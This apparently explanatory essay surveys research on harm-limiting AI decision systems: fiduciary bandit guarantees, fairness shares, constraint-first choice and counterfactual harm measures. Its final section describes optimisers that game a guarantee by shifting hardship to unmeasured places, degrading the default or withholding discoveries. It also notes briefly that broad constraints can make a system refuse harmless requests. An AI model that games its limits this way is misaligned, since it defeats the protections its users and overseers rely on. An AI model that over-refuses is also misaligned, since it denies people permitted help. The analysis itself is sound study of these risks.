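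In the paper's example, the default is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 0 to 30. A second option ranges from 0 to 20 and a third from 0 to 10, so the averages are 15, 10 and 5. Suppose the first user, who has to get the default, finds that it is worth 8. The system may then recommend the second option under any of the standards. The third option averages 5, so a delegate would never choose it and the ex post guarantee forbids it. Under the ex ante guarantee, the system can include it in a lottery with the second option. Since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, the system may recommend the third option at most 40 per cent of the time.

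If the default had been worth 12, even the ex ante guarantee would have ended the search after one user, although the second option would still have had an 8 in 21 chance of being better.

The order of trials matters too. Suppose the system gives the next user the second option for certain and it turns out to be worth 6. The system can then never try the third, because it has nothing worth more than 8 to balance it. The paper's algorithm therefore first plans the best sequence of lotteries, each over at most two untried options. It then follows the plan until it finds something better than the default or has no permissible lottery left.

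If the algorithm finds a better option, it uses that option in a second phase to offset the risk of trying the rest. Suppose the second option is worth 9. The third might still be worth 10, and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of the second and a quarter chance of the third averages exactly 8. The algorithm offers this lottery to each user in turn until one draws the third option, which takes four users on average. In the last phase, everyone gets the best option found.

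With enough users, the algorithm does almost as well as any system could under the ex ante guarantee. But the guarantee can greatly reduce the total reward. With 30 options and rewards of up to 30, the paper's formula implies that in at least one case a system free to explore does at least 19 times as well. In other cases, the ex post guarantee yields less than a sixth as much as the ex ante one, and in others, a delegate yields about a sixth as much as the ex post guarantee. Bahar and colleagues built these cases to make the losses large. If the rewards are evenly spread and the default looks only slightly better than the rest, the ex ante guarantee reduces the total reward by at most an eighth.

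### A road that only the service knows

Suppose earlier trips have shown the navigation service a road that takes 25 minutes, and commuters don't know about it. Their default is still the 30-minute road. If the service sends a driver down the untested road with probability q and down the 25-minute road otherwise, the ex ante guarantee requires

40q + 25(1 − q) ≤ 30, so q ≤ 1/3.

The service could not explore without the 25-minute road. Having that road means somebody will test the new road after three drivers on average. The new road has a 0.2 chance of taking only 20 minutes, so each later driver can expect to save another minute.

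The driver has a strong objection, because the service could have got her to work in 25 minutes for certain and instead gave her a gamble that averages 30. The guarantee compares her with someone who has no app, but she opened the app for its information. Similarly, a financial adviser who knows of a safe account paying 5 per cent fails her client if she puts his money into a gamble with an expected return of 3 per cent, the rate he would have earned alone. Bahar and colleagues describe fiduciary duty as acting in the client's interest with all one's knowledge, which is the delegate standard, and present their guarantee as a compromise. The guarantee therefore falls short of the duty named in the title *Fiduciary Bandits*.

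The lottery doesn't reduce the total expected delay from testing the road either. Sending one driver for certain adds 15 minutes to her expected travel time, compared with the 25-minute road. The lottery adds five expected minutes per driver, but it takes three drivers on average to get one test, so the total is still 15. The lottery spreads the risk, but whoever draws the untested road then faces 40 expected minutes, so the arrangement fails Frick's decomposition test.

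The service's operators can reply that they know about the 25-minute road only because earlier drivers tried it. That is a fair reason for her to take a turn trying out roads, but it is based on what users owe one another, not on the operators' loyalty to her.

*Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments* (Ngo, Stapleton and colleagues, 2021) gives a weaker guarantee to people who can refuse a recommended treatment, such as a vaccine. Its system picks a few people at random to explore and recommends the option the data favour to everyone else, and nobody can tell which group she is in. If 95 of every 100 recommendations save two minutes and five lose ten, following one saves 1.4 minutes on average, so a sensible person follows it. But five of those recommendations are bad according to the information the system has. Bahar and colleagues rule this out by judging each recommendation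 on that information. Their version for users who can refuse also hides the exploring user in a group, but the guarantee still applies to her.

### Faster planning, minimum shares and equal burdens

The original algorithm has to consider every possible set of untried options, and with 30 options there are more than a billion. The 2025 successor by the same researchers takes a number of steps roughly proportional to K log K for K options. It works only if the options expected to be worse than the default can be ranked so that each is at least as likely as the next to exceed any given reward.

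In one of its examples, the default is worth 0 and four untried options average 2, 1, −1 and −2. A cautious system tries the two promising options first. If both turn out to be worth less than 0, which happens about four times in a thousand, it has to stop exploring. A better plan starts with a lottery that gives the first user a one-third chance of the option averaging 2 and a two-thirds chance of the one averaging −1. The lottery averages exactly 0, so it keeps the guarantee, but the first user could have expected 2 from the better option. An optimiser uses any margin above the guarantee to experiment, so users who explore tend to get only the guaranteed minimum.

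Other guarantees suit decisions that affect everybody at once. *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (Manupriya, Himanshu and colleagues, 2025) guarantees each person a fixed share of the best result that person could have had. Suppose a city has 100 residents and two possible projects. Project A is worth 1 to one resident and nothing to the others. Project B is worth 0.01 to each of the other 99 and nothing to the first. If the city maximises the total, it spends its whole budget on A, because 1 is more than 0.99. If it guarantees all residents half of their best result, it has to divide the budget equally, and the total falls only to 0.995.

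Such a promise can be impossible to keep. Two residents who want opposite things can't both have more than half of their best result. The city can always guarantee each resident 1/n of their best result by funding all n projects equally.

If the city also has to learn what residents value, it will fall short of the promise at first. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the algorithm's total shortfall over 10,000 decisions is at most about 1,000, and Manupriya and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always keep it below about 100. The average shortfall per decision shrinks with time. But the total combines all residents' shortfalls, so it doesn't show which residents got less than each resident was promised.

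A designer may also want to share hardship equally between groups. *Signed Exposure* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026) studies chatbots that contact strangers on a user's behalf, which some people welcome and others find a nuisance. In a survey of 2,499 users of a dating platform, women were less willing than men to deal with such chatbots. By the paper's calculations, if a platform contacted the most willing tenth of each group, women would receive 1.7 times as many unwanted contacts per person as men. To equalise unwanted contacts, it would have to contact women at 70 per cent of the rate for men. A platform cannot equalise both contact rates and unwanted contacts whenever the most willing members of one group are less willing than those of the other.

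Efficiency hardly affects the choice, because equal contact rates would reduce welcome contacts by at most 2.3 per cent compared with ignoring the groups. The accuracy of the platform's estimates matters more. If it estimated women's willingness less accurately, it would contact more women and choose them less well, both of which would increase their burden. In simulations, a system that learned without any limit initially placed too much of the burden on the less willing group.

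Requiring equal burdens across groups does not limit how heavy those burdens are. A platform could double unwanted contact for both men and women and still maintain parity. Parity between groups also does not guarantee any particular woman a limit on the unwanted contact she receives.

### Constraints that come before the objective

A system often has several limits to respect, and they don't all apply in every case. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) propose that an AI system first remove every option that breaches a constraint relevant to the situation, then choose the most useful option left. Helpfulness therefore can't make up for a breach of someone's privacy, whereas in a weighted sum it could.

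Adjusting the weights may not be enough. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a document. In one case the document is her own, and in another it contains a stranger's medical records. If the system gives the possible answers the same scores in both cases, any given set of weights will lead to the same choice in both, though the right choice differs. The designer has to make the system take account of whose document it is.

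If no option satisfies the moral limit, the system should ask for clarification, refuse or refer the matter to a person. For example, a navigation service that is not allowed to send a driver down an untested road without her consent could ask her for it.

Putting constraints first does not settle how strict they should be. Zhou and colleagues accept that broad constraints may lead a system to refuse harmless requests, that narrow ones may miss dangerous requests, and that the part that recognises the situation may fail in unfamiliar cases. They also allow constraints that apply only above a certain probability of harm, which brings back the problem of how much risk a right permits. The paper is a proposal and does not test a working system.

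### Measuring harm by what would have happened

All these formulas need a figure for hardship. Richens and colleagues turn their comparison with a default into a formula:

harm = the expected value of max(0, welfare under the default − actual welfare).

As before, a gain above the default counts as zero harm. The designer then subtracts λ × harm from welfare. The two treatments each save 80 per cent of patients, but their expected harms are 0 and 0.1, so with λ = 1 they score 0.8 and 0.7.

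Penalising harm differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, though the amount varies widely. Her automated assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens, or cancel the investment and return her $80. If it maximises the expected return, it multiplies by 20, which can turn a loss of $100 into one of $2,000. If its objective penalises variation, it never chooses the certain $10, and with a large enough penalty it cancels the investment, because the penalty treats the market's swings as if the assistant had caused them. If its objective penalises harm relative to leaving the investment alone, it never reduces her expected return, and with a large enough penalty it chooses the certain $10.

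Richens and colleagues also applied the method to a statistical model, based on clinical trials, of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. They defined harm as worse symptoms than without the drug. A dose somewhat lower than the one that gave the greatest average improvement reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the improvement by only 2 per cent.

The paper argues that an objective based only on outcomes can't reliably avoid harm. Suppose one of two treatments sometimes kills patients. A designer could give extra weight to deaths after that treatment, but if the disease then changed so that the other treatment killed patients, this weighting would favour the wrong one. The paper proves that every such objective can fail like this under some change of conditions, even if the system learns afresh from new data. The proof does not show how common such changes are.

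The main difficulty is finding out what would have happened otherwise. A trial can show that half of untreated patients and 80 per cent of treated patients survive, but nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. The harm could be anywhere from 0, if the 20 per cent who die after treatment would all have died anyway, to 0.2, if they would all have lived. The two treatments have identical trial figures, so telling them apart requires knowing how each one works. Richens and colleagues arrive at 0.1 for the dangerous treatment by assuming that it kills patients regardless of whether they would have recovered without it.

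Sawant and Stensrud avoid the problem by using expected utility, which depends only on averages that a trial can estimate. But the ranking of treatments then depends on the utility scale. Their tuberculosis example has six outcomes, from death to a full cure. If the outcomes score 1 to 6, strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics and no treatment all average 3.5. If they score 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics rank first and no treatment last. Scores of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 reverse that ranking, although all three scales put the outcomes in the same order.

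*Quantifying Harm* (2022), by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, builds on a definition of causation that handles the case of the drone and the rebels. To test whether an action caused a loss, the definition lets us hold some other facts as they actually were. The rebels did not destroy the refugee camp, because the drone bombed it first. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the drone, the refugees survive, so the bombing caused their deaths. Richens and colleagues object that this approach takes too much computation for all but simple models and could not handle their drug example.

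More recent work extends the counterfactual approach. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to systems that make a series of decisions, and separates the share of people an action harms from the amount they lose. For example, a choice that delays one person in five by a minute harms a larger share of people than one that causes one in a thousand to lose an eye, but each person harmed loses far less. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that outsiders can use an AI system's behaviour to estimate roughly how much harm its decisions would do according to its own model of the world. Such an estimate could help an auditor, but the system's model may be wrong.

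### How a limit can fail

A limit covers only the hardship that the designer measures. The aripiprazole calculation leaves out side effects, so it can't show that the lower dose is the least harmful overall. An optimiser can also shift hardship to where nobody measures it. For example, a benefits office that guarantees nobody will queue for more than an hour can keep its guarantee by replacing the queue with a form that takes two hours to fill in, even though claimants then lose more time than before.

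The system can also make the default worse. Suppose everyone relies on the navigation service, the local radio station stops its traffic reports, and a driver without the app now needs 35 minutes instead of 30. The service can then send a user down the untested road with probability two-thirds instead of one-third. Similarly, a social platform that promised to leave no user worse off than a non-user could lower its own standard by making life harder for non-users, for example by reminding absent students of what they are missing.

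Withholding information has a similar effect. If the service told everyone about the 25-minute road, the default would become 25 minutes and the guarantee would forbid the test. The company can therefore experiment more freely on its users if it keeps its discoveries secret. A designer could fix the default at what people had before the system existed, but that becomes less relevant as roads and medicines change. She could instead set it at what users are entitled to. If that includes the best route the service knows, the guarantee becomes the delegate standard.

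A strict limit can also prevent learning that would benefit the person it protects. If the commuters make the same trip every day, a guarantee for each trip keeps the first driver on the 30-minute road indefinitely. A guarantee for each month would let the service send her down a different road, because she expects to make up the lost ten minutes by the sixth day. A monthly guarantee doesn't help the first patient, whose injury may be permanent.
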